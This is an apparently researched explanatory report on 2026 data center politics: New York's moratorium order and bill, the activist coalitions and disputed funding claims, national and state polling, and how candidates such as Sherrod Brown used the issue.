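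A 60 MW university data center is exempt under the order if it is used mainly for education or qualifying academic research, whether the university is public or private. The bill's exemption is narrower. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the facility must serve research, and a public research institution must own most of it, operate it or otherwise control it. A state university's research supercomputer would qualify, but a private university's would not, and neither would a public university's center for online teaching. The bill's text does not support DLA Piper's summary, which lists the same exemptions for education, research and medical care under both measures.

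The order is stricter than the bill for a 100 MW site where builders have poured the foundations but are still waiting for the air permit. The order has no exemption for construction already under way, so DEC must hold the application unless it was complete before July 14. The bill would exempt the site from its pause, but signing it would not free the project, because the order would remain in force unless Hochul withdrew or changed it.

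A site that already has every state permit it needs could keep building under either measure.

### Why Hochul acted alone

Shortly before the June vote, Hochul did not seem to favor a statewide pause. She told reporters about the proposal, "It's not a statewide approach necessarily, but it's something I'm looking at intensely", according to Bloomberg Government. She had long held that data centers should cover their own energy costs, but had not endorsed a moratorium. In a petition from the weeks after the vote, *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, organizers objected that Hochul had suggested leaving the matter to municipalities. They argued that volunteer planning boards in rural towns were no match for billion-dollar companies.

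By July 14 Hochul had adopted a statewide approach. When she announced the order, she warned that data centers threatened to raise utility bills and deplete natural resources, the Rockland County Business Journal reported. She also promised "the strongest standards in the nation for data center development".

Hochul's staff told Axios that she used an order because she wanted to move as quickly as possible while continuing to work with the Legislature (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). A staff member also described the bill as complicated, according to Foley & Lardner.

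The speed argument is only partly convincing, and the bill's complexity better explains Hochul's choice. Under the final section of the text published by the New York State Senate, the act would have taken effect immediately, so signing it in July would have stopped permits just as fast. An order was quicker than negotiating a different bill and getting both chambers to pass it. It also let Hochul impose a pause at once, with a higher threshold, without accepting the rate classes, renewable energy minimums and wage rules in the Legislature's version.

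Some lawyers have compared the order to Hochul's handling of New York City's congestion toll in 2024, Foley & Lardner reported. In that case too, she acted on her own to change a policy that the Legislature had passed. The comparison is imperfect because the toll was already law, while Hochul still has to decide whether the data center bill becomes law.

### The campaign for a signature

The order made the bill less urgent. Two weeks after Hochul signed the order, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) described the bill as a lower priority. French reported on July 27 that Democratic lawmakers still wanted Hochul to sign parts of the bill into law, especially its ratepayer protections and labor standards. Kelles called signing the full bill "the next important step".

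Environmental groups have praised the moratorium but criticized how the state is carrying it out. In a November statement, Earthjustice said Hochul had done "the right thing," though it called the plans for the study too narrow. The groups and their allies in the Legislature have been demanding a longer comment period, more hearings and a broader study, which would bring parts of the bill into the governor's own process. On December 2, Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the bill, which many upstate residents and environmental advocates want Hochul to sign.

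A six-month wait for the governor to act on a bill is not unusual in Albany. The Legislature passed more than 750 bills in the 2026 session, and curbs on data centers topped the list awaiting action in September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The governor's deadline depends on when the Legislature formally delivers a bill, not when it votes. Legislative leaders usually spread deliveries over the rest of the year, in consultation with the governor's office.

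The governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill that arrives while the Legislature is in session. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law. After the Legislature's final adjournment, the governor has 30 days, and a bill left unsigned dies, which is called a pocket veto. Foley & Lardner described the data center bill as already on Hochul's desk in July, but that cannot have been literally true, because either deadline would have passed long before December.

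Hochul could also sign the bill on the condition that the Legislature amend it. In such a deal, the governor and legislative leaders agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the Legislature passes the changes the following year in what New York calls a chapter amendment. The RAISE Act reached its final form through a chapter amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026. A similar deal on data centers could, for example, raise the bill's threshold to 50 MW while keeping the separate rate classes.

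If Hochul vetoed the bill, an override would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. The bill passed in June with 43 votes in the Senate and 102 in the Assembly. But New York's legislators rarely override a veto, and the current Legislature's term ends on December 31. After that, supporters would have to introduce and pass a new bill. If the Legislature delivers the current bill on the last day of the year, after its final adjournment, Hochul would have until January 30, 2027, to decide.

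## Who are the activists?

More than 800 groups in 49 states oppose some 1,500 planned data centers, with no overall leader. Teirstein and Yoder (2026), in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, describe a series of separate fights that only look like one movement. Residents organize around a single site, but state alliances link these local groups and lobby legislators, and national organizations provide lawyers and publicity and call for a nationwide halt.

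### Residents' groups in New York

A fight over a proposed data center in Lansing, a Finger Lakes town of 11,000 just north of Ithaca, has lasted more than a year. TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that moved into AI data centers, signed an 80-year lease on 183 acres of a closed coal plant there, according to Inside Climate News' *A Data Center Could Be Coming to an Upstate New York Town*. Town officials proposed a one-year moratorium on some construction while they rewrote the zoning code. Residents and trade unionists were among the moratorium's fiercest opponents, according to Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing debates year-long construction moratorium amid controversy over proposed AI data center*, and the town board withdrew it in late 2025.

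That December, the zoning board of appeals ruled 3–2 that a data center was a form of "general processing", which the site's zoning already allowed. Two local groups, FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now, sued to overturn the ruling (*Groups sue Lansing zoning board over data center ruling*, 2026), and a judge has let the case proceed. A petition against the project drew more than 19,700 signatures, 17,000 of them from New York State, according to 607NewsNow. That is more than the town's population, so many of the signers must live elsewhere, and the petition is good evidence of concern across the region but not of what most people in Lansing want.

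On November 18, 2026, the town board voted 3–2 to ban data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The two members who voted no also had doubts about data centers, but preferred a temporary pause and more work on regulations, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026). The ban may not take effect because, under New York law, a zoning change needs three-quarters of the board if the owners of at least 20 percent of the affected land protest in writing. In Lansing, that means four votes. A TeraWulf representative delivered such a protest the night before the vote, and its validity was still in question on December 2, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026).

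FLX Strong's members live nearby, but some have organized before. In readMedia's *Hundreds of FLX Residents Turn Out for Data Center Ban In Lansing* (2026), the group identified Renee Vogelsang as a local resident and as the New York director of Frack Action, which campaigned against gas drilling in the state. Its statement the next day, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), described her only as a resident and a member of FLX Strong, and listed a press contact with an email address at a public relations firm. FLX Strong has more professional help than the word "residents" suggests, though that doesn't make the local opposition fake.

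Residents of East Fishkill, in the Hudson Valley, organized after hearing of a plan for a 1,000 MW data center near Interstate 84. They petitioned, rallied and spoke at town board meetings before any developer had applied, and the board responded with a three-year moratorium and a task force. Many residents want no data center there at all. This account comes from Food & Water Watch's *Local Activists Highlight East Fishkill Data Center Fight* (2026), and the organization had an interest in stressing local support. Still, a town board would be unlikely to adopt a pause three times as long as the Legislature's without real pressure from voters. By August, organized groups had joined in, including For the Many, which has paid staff, and a chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America.

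The main opponent of a 500 MW data center proposed in Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester, is the government of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose territory borders the industrial park where the developer wants to build. (The site is separate from the one in the Town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo.) The Nation opposed industrial development there years before anyone proposed a data center, because its citizens hunt and gather medicines in the adjoining woods and wetlands. It has gone to court with lawyers from Earthjustice. Because the Nation objects to heavy industry beside its land, a new noise limit or a payment to the host town would do little to address its concerns.

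Residents in other New York fights have also drawn on local history. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reports that at a June meeting on the Town of Tonawanda project, one resident brought up Love Canal, the nearby neighborhood where homes and a school stood on buried toxic waste. Elsewhere, officials took the lead. The town supervisor of Perth, in Fulton County, defended a one-year moratorium as a way to keep control local, and St. Lawrence County urged its towns to consider their own.

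Residents' groups like these rely heavily on volunteers, and outsiders can seldom check their finances. A US nonprofit that takes in $50,000 a year or less usually files only a short notice with the IRS, which doesn't include its donors or budget.

### Utah and the rural South

Engelfried's best-known example of an unusual alliance comes from Utah, where opposition to the Stratos project united environmentalists with "more conservative groups like Mormon Women for Ethical Government". The group, founded by Latter-day Saint women in 2017, describes itself as nonpartisan. The article, republished by Truthdig, mentions the group in only one clause and doesn't name any members or describe any joint action. It is therefore better evidence that the groups both opposed Stratos than that they worked together.

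The environmental side is easier to identify. Deeda Seed, who helped mobilize the first protest, is a paid campaigner for the Center for Biological Diversity, a national conservation group. Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, has sued on behalf of five Box Elder County residents who argue that officials did not adequately consult them. The Alliance took in about $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other recent years, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report.

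The Dogwood Alliance, a forest protection group in the South, got involved because of data centers' demand for power. Its campaigns director, Michél Legendre, worries that data centers will give new business to gas companies and to plants that burn wood for electricity. Legendre acknowledged that established organizations had been caught off guard, which "forced communities to do the initial organizing work themselves".

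Some of those communities are very conservative. Donald Trump won Coweta County, Georgia, by about 30 points, and Steve Swope, an organizer there, avoids mentioning carbon emissions because the subject would alienate potential allies. In Prince William County, Virginia, Elena Schlossberg also avoids discussing climate change. Her coalition backed a Republican candidate in a successful effort to unseat Democrats who supported data centers.

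Both examples appear in *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), a report by Power the Future, an advocacy group that supports fossil fuel production. The report presents them as proof that environmentalists disguise their agenda to win over conservatives. A simpler explanation is that local leaders chose arguments their neighbors already agreed with. They left out climate change, the argument that matters most to many national groups, which those groups would probably have included if they were directing the local opposition.

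### Black environmental organizers

Many Black organizers see data centers as the latest case of companies putting polluting industry in neighborhoods that have little say over it. Memphis Community Against Pollution grew out of a campaign that helped defeat an oil pipeline through Black neighborhoods in 2021. The group and another Black-led organization, Young, Gifted & Green, later challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data center in Memphis and the lack of public oversight.

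In October 2022, before Musk had founded xAI, more than 30 organizations were fighting a huge data center project in Prince William County. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore gives Memphis too much credit for the movement as a whole by tracing the current struggle largely to that city. But Memphis did make data centers a prominent environmental justice issue, and national lawyers followed. Earthjustice, the Southern Environmental Law Center and the NAACP have since worked together on a planned suit over xAI's gas turbines in neighboring Mississippi.

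Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, came to the issue by knocking on doors before the November election. Davis asks people about their problems before asking them to vote, and they almost always bring up utility bills and data centers. Organizers in this tradition want protection from pollution, but Mahoney says they also want a real say in whether anyone builds data centers in their communities at all. A developer could meet the first demand with cleaner generators, but giving communities a say would require it to give up some control over the decision.

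### State alliances

Statewide groups often have more experience than the residents they help. Citizens Action Coalition, a long-established consumer and environmental group in Indiana led by Kerwin Olson, called for a statewide data center moratorium in October 2024, a year before any national organization called for a nationwide one. It has worked with communities to stop at least a dozen projects and organized 27 groups behind its demand, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026). It also negotiated a settlement intended to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills.

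The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network helps towns and counties adopt moratoriums. Estimates of how many had adopted one ranged from 17 to 25 within a few days in June. The highest figure included tribal governments, which may explain part of the gap. Rania Masri, the network's co-director, wants enforceable rules and an end to growing corporate subsidies.

Virginia's Data Center Reform Coalition, as its name implies, mainly wants reform. It has more than 50 member organizations and is convened by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a land conservation group. The council's wealthy backers include the candy heiress Jacqueline Mars, who gave at least $100,000 in 2020. Power the Future found about 60 Facebook and Instagram ads on data centers that the council had paid for. Many were about electricity bills, and the council's name was on them.

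### National organizations

Food & Water Watch, founded in 2005 and based in Washington, has done the most to turn local opposition into a national demand. In October 2025 it became the first national organization to call for a full nationwide moratorium, and that December it sent Congress a letter with more than 230 signers. It has organizers in several states, including Eric Weltman in New York.

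It does not disclose its individual donors. According to Power the Future, its largest institutional gifts in 2023 were $6.1 million from the Columbus Foundation and $2.15 million from the Santa Barbara Foundation. Both are community foundations, which manage donor-advised funds. A person puts money into such a fund, takes a tax deduction, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The foundation's name appears on the recipient's records, so the public can't tell who the donor was. Power the Future infers that both gifts came through such funds, which is likely but unproven.

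Food & Water Watch officially wants a pause but may want more. Its slogan is "No New Data Centers", and its *One-Year Data Center Moratorium is Prudent Response to AI Industry Assault* (2026) calls it "a question of if – not how" the industry can ever operate responsibly. A developer could reasonably suspect that a year of study would not change the organization's position.

The Sierra Club's position is more moderate, despite its toolkit for residents titled *Stop AI Data Centers*. Its national organization did not sign a second letter, in June 2026, calling for a nationwide halt. Jeremy Fisher, a senior adviser there, told Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, that data centers "can and should be powered with renewable energy". Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch disagrees, pointing to an Oregon solar farm that Amazon won at auction by outbidding a Washington utility. If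 a data center takes clean power that homes would have used, the homes may have to rely on gas instead. This is a good objection to buying existing supply, but it is much weaker when a company pays for a new solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

Some of the links between these groups are informal. Saul Levin worked for the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate and labor groups that closed at the end of 2025. He started a group chat on Signal for people opposing data centers, which now has about 350 members in 40 states, according to Yoder. A resident who has just heard of a project can ask other members how they fought theirs.

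### The Stop Data Centers Coalition

On June 11, 2026, a week after the New York vote, Food & Water Watch and seven partners launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Its coordinating committee includes Citizens Action Coalition and the North Carolina network, along with Our Revolution, which grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, and Third Act, which organizes older Americans. The coalition promised to share resources, support local campaigns and press for state and national moratoriums.

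Engelfried reported that more than 500 organizations from 47 states had joined the coalition, but that number appears to count the groups that signed the June letter to Congress. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports more than 520 signatories and announces the coalition separately. Signing a letter takes much less commitment than joining a campaign. The number of states is also uncertain. The headline gives 47, the text gives 48, and Food & Water Watch's page the next day gives "every state in the country".

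Members also have different goals. Third Act asked for time "to get it right", while MediaJustice, which works on technology and racial justice, wants moratoriums until communities have the power and protections they deserve. A halt satisfies both for now, but strong new regulations might satisfy only Third Act.

There is little evidence that the coalition has done anything in its own name since its launch. Food & Water Watch and Senator Gonzalez led an August tour of 14 New York sites with existing or proposed large data centers. About 100 New York organizations signed Food & Water Watch's July 13 letter (2026) urging Hochul to sign the bill, including Citizens for Lysander, the NAACP's state conference and several orders of Catholic sisters. In November, 115 groups called for a data center moratorium on public lands, apparently as a separate effort (Common Dreams, *Coalition of 115 Groups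 Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The coalition may have helped its members behind the scenes, but most of this work would probably have happened without it.

### How grassroots is it?

Critics make two different charges. One is that national environmental groups direct the opposition, and the other is that foreign money pays for it.

The first charge is partly right about legislation. Weltman told Wired that New York's original three-year moratorium bill was "our idea". Power the Future concludes that Food & Water Watch wrote the bill, which goes further than the quotation. The version that passed in June also drew on many other proposals. Still, a national organization came up with the most famous part of the legislation. The organizations are also much less bipartisan than the public. Power the Future could not identify any conservative groups among the signers of the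 December 2025 letter. The signers of New York's July letter lean the same way and include Indivisible chapters, Progressive Democrats of America and the Party for Socialism and Liberation.

The charge is much weaker for local fights. Power the Future concedes that the residents are real and their concerns legitimate, but argues that their talking points came from Washington. It cites supposedly identical wording in material from three states. The wording on water differs, though. The Virginia letter mentions "millions of gallons", the Wisconsin toolkit "vast volumes of water", and the Georgia material a specific withdrawal of 6 million gallons a day. People worried about the same kind of building would raise the same subjects. Toolkits do spread arguments, and the 34-page Wisconsin one includes advice on tracking permits and pitching stories to reporters. This kind of help can make a residents'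 group far more effective if the residents want it.

Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, says the national groups are following residents' lead. That fits East Fishkill and Legendre's account of the South, but it fits Utah less well, since Seed and other experienced activists mobilized the first protesters there.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum claimed in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* counted nearly $40 million from foreign donors to groups that signed the December letter. Almost $14 million of it came from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, whose foundation replied that its grants had nothing to do with the letter. More than half of Wyss's share went to the Indivisible Project, which is best known for organizing against Trump. The total covers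 grants for any purpose, so it shows that foreign donors support some of the signers, but not that they paid anyone to oppose a data center.

There is even less evidence for claims about China. Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind Stratos, accused Alliance for a Better Utah and a Democratic consulting firm of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it, and NPR found no sign in the nonprofit's tax records of the millions O'Leary had alleged. OpenAI did ban a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers, but the posts drew little attention. Owen (2026) argues in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have aggressively amplified the opposition, though that would not mean they created it.

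*I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) reviews the main allegations and finds the evidence weak. Masley accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe American groups, including ones that share leaders with the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL). The PSL's upstate branch joined FLX Strong and several other groups at a press conference against the Lansing project. It is fair to ask about the PSL's presence, but it was one group among many, and no public evidence shows foreign money behind the Lansing campaign.

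The industry has been organizing at the state level too. The Data Center Coalition, a national trade group backed by large technology companies, registered several new nonprofits with names such as Oregon Connects and Pennsylvania Connects, according to Baumhardt (2026), in *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*. The nonprofits ran similar video ads. In East Fishkill, by contrast, neighbors organized before the professionals came.

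## What do opponents object to, and why do both parties' voters agree?

Opponents most often object to how much water and electricity data centers use. They also mention pollution, damage to neighborhoods and higher bills, and many distrust the AI industry or the way it wins approval for its projects. In most national polls, majorities in both parties oppose a data center near their homes. But Republicans object less strongly, and many of them still want the country to build more.

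### The reasons people give

In April 2026 the polling firm Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views of a local data center in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. About one in five cited local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses. A similar share cited economic harm, including higher utility bills. Sixteen percent cited pollution, including noise, and most of the remaining answers concerned AI itself.

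The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults, produced a similar ranking. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". When the researchers listed five factors, ranging from local resources to AI development, close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said all five had influenced them. That figure is probably too high, because people readily agree to items on a list.

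Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied unsolicited opinions about data centers on Reddit. They searched for terms such as "data center" and "server farms" and, after filtering, had 798 posts and 102,328 comments, the latest from January 2026. A language model, DeepSeek v3.1, classified 31 percent of the posts as against data centers, 12 percent as in favor and 57 percent as neither. It was the best of four models tested on 300 posts that two reviewers with engineering backgrounds had already labeled. Its agreement with the reviewers was 83 percent as high as their agreement with each other.

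The model also wrote a short explanation of each label. Software sorted the explanations for 243 opposing posts into four clusters by similarity of meaning, leaving five posts over:

- resource use and scarcity: 104 posts, or 42.8 percent
- disputed approvals and secrecy: 83 posts, or 34.2 percent
- political opposition, such as calls for a pause: 31 posts, or 12.8 percent
- accountability, including who pays: 20 posts, or 8.2 percent

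The two largest shares are best read with caution. The labeling rules counted any post that expressed concern about water or electricity as opposed, which made resource arguments more likely to rank first. The second cluster covers much more than secrecy. Its ten most typical words include "grid", "planning", "tax" and "land", but none that refers to secrecy. The post chosen to represent it complains that New Brunswick, in Canada, was trying to attract a 400 MW data center while warning residents about power shortages.

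Reddit posts can show which arguments circulate, but not how many residents hold them. As Koyama and colleagues acknowledge, Reddit users do not represent affected communities, and some of these posts are not from the United States. Popular posts are an even worse guide, because the phrases that drew the most engagement came from just three news stories, one of them about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause. Still, Reddit and the surveys have different weaknesses, and water and power are the top concerns in both.

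### How many people object

Several good national polls in 2026 asked about building a data center nearby. The research service Heatmap Pro has the longest trend, having asked the same question four times in a year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares two surveys taken months apart. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports the lowest opposition of these polls, from a survey by the research firm Public First with ITIF, a technology think tank that favors building data centers.

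| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% | 27% | Strongly oppose: Democrats 56%, independents 48%, Republicans 39% |
| University of Virginia | Published June 17 | More than 3,200 adults | 65% | Under 20% | Majorities of all groups oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% | Oppose: Democrats 69%, Republicans 54%, independents 53% |
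| Heatmap Pro, via NationofChange | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | Not reported | Opposition minus support: Democrats 75 points, independents 65, Republicans 43 |
| Public First and ITIF | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults | 46% | 26% | Would rather leave land unused: Democratic voters 56%, Republican voters 44% |

In polls taken the same week of August, Gallup found 75 percent opposition and Public First found 46 percent. The samples differed, but the treatment of undecided people probably mattered more. In the Public First poll, 28 percent neither supported nor opposed a local data center, while almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. Some people who would say no if pressed evidently choose a middle answer when they can.

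The rise in opposition is more certain than its exact level. In Heatmap Pro's polls, opposition rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in February, about 70 percent in May and 75 percent in August. Annenberg measured a 12-point rise between early spring and early summer.

Support for a moratorium is also substantial. In a DHM Research poll reported by VanderHart (2026), two-thirds of Oregon voters favored temporarily blocking new AI data centers, and nearly three-quarters opposed tax breaks for them. In a national poll of 2,585 registered voters taken June 1–4, 62 percent wanted local governments to be cautious about approvals and 24 percent wanted them to encourage data centers, according to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026). Voters can want caution without wanting a pause, so the national result is less relevant to New York's bill than the Oregon result.

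### Distance, wording and promises

Fewer people oppose data centers elsewhere than in their own community, but many still do. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 60 percent opposed one in their community, while 48 percent thought building more was bad for the country (*RealClearPolling's Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*). Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, tested the "not in my backyard" explanation in February. Only 8 percent supported building AI data centers close to other people's homes but not near their own community, while 52 percent did not want them close to where anyone lives.

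Most opponents have never knowingly lived near a data center. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which 8 percent of Americans were sure there was one near their home, although 38 percent live within five miles of one. Older centers can go unnoticed for years, which is some reason to doubt the worst fears about every project, but a small older center is a poor guide to living next to a 300 MW campus.

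Support also depends on a data center's stated purpose. When Public First asked about building more data centers in America, support exceeded opposition by 18 points for those used for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opposition exceeded support by 2 points for those used to train AI models. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that on November 3, an average of 76 percent voted for restrictions on local measures that used the words "data center", compared with 64 percent on measures that didn't. The measures came from different towns, so their wording may not explain the whole gap.

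Promises can win people over, at least in a survey. When the Rainey Center, a policy organization, told voters that many modern data centers reuse their cooling water for up to ten years, 37 percent said they were more supportive and 6 percent less. Hearing about grid upgrades made 42 percent more supportive. But "more supportive" may only mean less hostile, and at a real hearing an opponent would answer each claim. Framing can also have the opposite effect. Noble Predictive Insights reported in *Arizona Voters Want the Brakes Put on New Data Centers* (2026) that Arizona voters became firmer in their opposition when pollsters asked them to weigh investment against pressure on the state's resources.

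The University of Virginia researchers asked non-supporters what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. About 82 percent of the sample were non-supporters, so winning over half of them would raise support from about 18 percent to about 59 percent. Paying every resident of a median-sized county that much would cost $240 million. People answering a hypothetical question have little reason to name their lowest price, so a real offer might win over more people or far fewer.

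### Secrecy

Some residents object to the secrecy around a project, whatever its physical effects. Non-disclosure agreements can cover the future tenant's name, the expected water use or the terms of a tax deal, and a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name may buy the land.

This secrecy makes other objections harder to resolve. If a county will not name the buyer, residents cannot check how much water the company's other sites use or whether it kept its promises there. One of the most popular stories in the Reddit study was about a Wyoming data center that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, and its headline included the words "no one knows who is using it". Participants in the Georgia workshop that Rogers and colleagues organized also wanted more public reporting of water use, because nobody could judge the facilities' combined effect.

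It is hard to tell how many people oppose data centers mainly because of secrecy. The University of Virginia's five factors did not include it, Gallup did not report it as a leading reason, and the Reddit cluster is too broad to give a figure. Secrecy probably matters most to people already involved in a local fight who have tried and failed to get information. Companies have also done less about secrecy than about water and electricity costs. Koyama and colleagues note that Microsoft and Google made commitments on water in 2026, and Microsoft also made commitments on electricity costs, but that these set no common rules for publishing incentive agreements or consulting residents.

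### Distrust of AI

A data center is also one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town board can refuse. Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, attributes the opposition partly to "growing concern about AI in general". His firm's comparison of ten kinds of local development supports this view. Support exceeded opposition by 21 points for a new warehouse and by 2 points for a power plant, but opposition exceeded support by 20 points for a data center. Power plants can also be noisy, pollute and use a lot of water, so physical effects alone are unlikely to explain why data centers are so much less popular.

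Annenberg's results complicate this explanation. Between the spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, but the share expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly. Heavy AI users were much less pessimistic about the technology than people who never used it. Yet 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers.

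Both findings can be right. Distrust of AI was already widespread, and 68 percent of Americans in both Annenberg surveys thought the government had done too little to regulate it. That distrust could have produced more opposition as people learned what the new buildings were for. Distrust alone is less likely to explain how quickly opposition grew, and news about bills, water and nearby projects probably contributed more to the speed.

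### What would remain if the bills and water were fixed?

Polls allow only a rough estimate of how many people would still object if data centers paid every cost they imposed on the grid and used almost no local water. In Gallup's April survey, at most about 70 percent of opponents mentioned resource use or economic harm. If all of them changed sides, the other 30 percent would still amount to about 21 percent of American adults. The true number would be higher, because many people have several reasons for objecting.

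Gallup found that 65 percent of people who were not worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a data center in their area, compared with 73 percent of those who were worried. If bills were the main cause of opposition, the gap should have been wider. Worry about the environment made more difference, but 52 percent of people without that worry were still opposed.

In the University of Virginia survey, 22 percent of non-supporters, or about 18 percent of everyone surveyed, would accept only a payment above $1 million. Fixing the bills and water would therefore probably turn a large majority against data centers into a closer split, but enough determined opponents would remain to fill a town hall. Residents would also have to believe the problems were fixed, which is difficult if the contracts are secret.

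### Why both parties' voters agree, and where they stop

Republican and Democratic opponents talk about data centers in similar terms. In the University of Virginia survey, "water" and "power" were by far the most common words in both parties' answers, though Democrats mentioned the environment much more often than Republicans did. Higher electricity bills are an obvious shared concern because voters in both parties pay them.

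People can oppose the same data center for different reasons. A conservative landowner with no view on climate change may still dislike losing farmland, worry that their house will lose value, and resent a tax exemption that local businesses do not get. A liberal neighbor may object to the gas plant that would power it and to another public concession to a very rich company. Both may want the town to decide. Polls rarely separate these motives by party, so the evidence for them comes more from organizers and candidates. But opposition is clearly strong in rural areas. In a University of Texas poll of 1,200 registered voters, taken August 5–13, 60 percent of rural Texans opposed a data center in their community (*San Angelo Live's New Polls Show Data Centers Issue is Toxic*, 2026).

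Republican and Democratic voters agree less when asked whether the country should build data centers. The Inquirer (2026) reported that in a poll of 760 likely Pennsylvania voters, taken August 17–21, six in ten did not want the United States to build AI data centers, but just over half of Republicans did. Public First found a similar divide on centers for training AI. Republican voters supported building more of them by 46 to 24 percent, and Democratic voters opposed it by 41 to 29 percent.

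Whether both parties' voters agree even about local data centers depends on the poll. In a July Politico/Public First survey, 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed development within three miles of their homes, compared with 33 percent of Donald Trump's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Trump has attacked communities that block data centers, TechRadar (2026) reported, so he disagrees with many of his own voters about data centers near their homes, but with fewer about data centers nationally.

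### How candidates used the issue

Politicians in both parties had courted data centers for years, and many changed course in 2026. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called the state "the epicenter of AI development", began pushing to restrict data centers in rural communities and end tax incentives for the industry, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who had welcomed the industry, imposed guardrails by executive order in August.

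Republicans used the issue against each other too. By September, the race for governor of Georgia had drawn $12.8 million in ads mentioning data centers, more than any other contest. Six of the nine ads attacked Burt Jones, who lost the Republican runoff in June, MPR News (2026) reported.

Ohio's Senate race became the best-known test of the issue. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who lost his Senate seat in 2024, spent millions of dollars on ads calling Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". As lieutenant governor, Husted had helped bring several large projects to the state. Brown accused him of pushing lawmakers to grant $2.5 billion in tax subsidies. Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* put the tax breaks Husted supported for past projects at tens of millions of dollars. Brown's much larger figure may cover the statewide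 tax exemption.

Both candidates had shifted their positions, and neither backed the full halt activists wanted. A decade earlier, Brown had celebrated Amazon's investments in central Ohio, according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). His ads broke with construction unions, whose members build data centers. Husted, who had fiercely backed the state's tax exemption, now wanted to stop granting it and said developers had "earned that backlash". He argued that local governments and residents should decide, which put him closer to many rural opponents than Brown's ads implied.

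Republican strategists thought the attacks were working. In August the party's Senate campaign committee warned AI companies in a private memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" (The Inquirer, 2026). It added that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one" (*Axios' GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*, 2026). The committee had an incentive to sound alarmed, since it wanted the companies to spend money on improving public opinion.

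Brown led by 48.6 to 46.5 percent, with 87 percent of the vote counted, when the Associated Press declared him the winner (Zuckerman and Tobias, *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, 2026). Trump had carried Ohio by 11.2 points two years earlier. In a race this close, the ads may have made the difference, but the result doesn't prove that they did. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek before the election that the biggest factor was Trump's falling popularity (Stevenson, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*, 2026). Democrats also took Republican Senate seats in Texas, North Carolina and South Carolina, which suggests a wider swing.

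Analysts disagree about how much the issue affected voting nationally. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in exit polls named data centers among their top issues. A Hart Research poll for Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But voters can call an issue important and prefer one party on it without changing their vote. Lundry argues that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. That fits Brown's campaign, which tied data centers to tax breaks and electric bills far more than to fears about AI.

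## Do data centers raise other customers' electricity bills?

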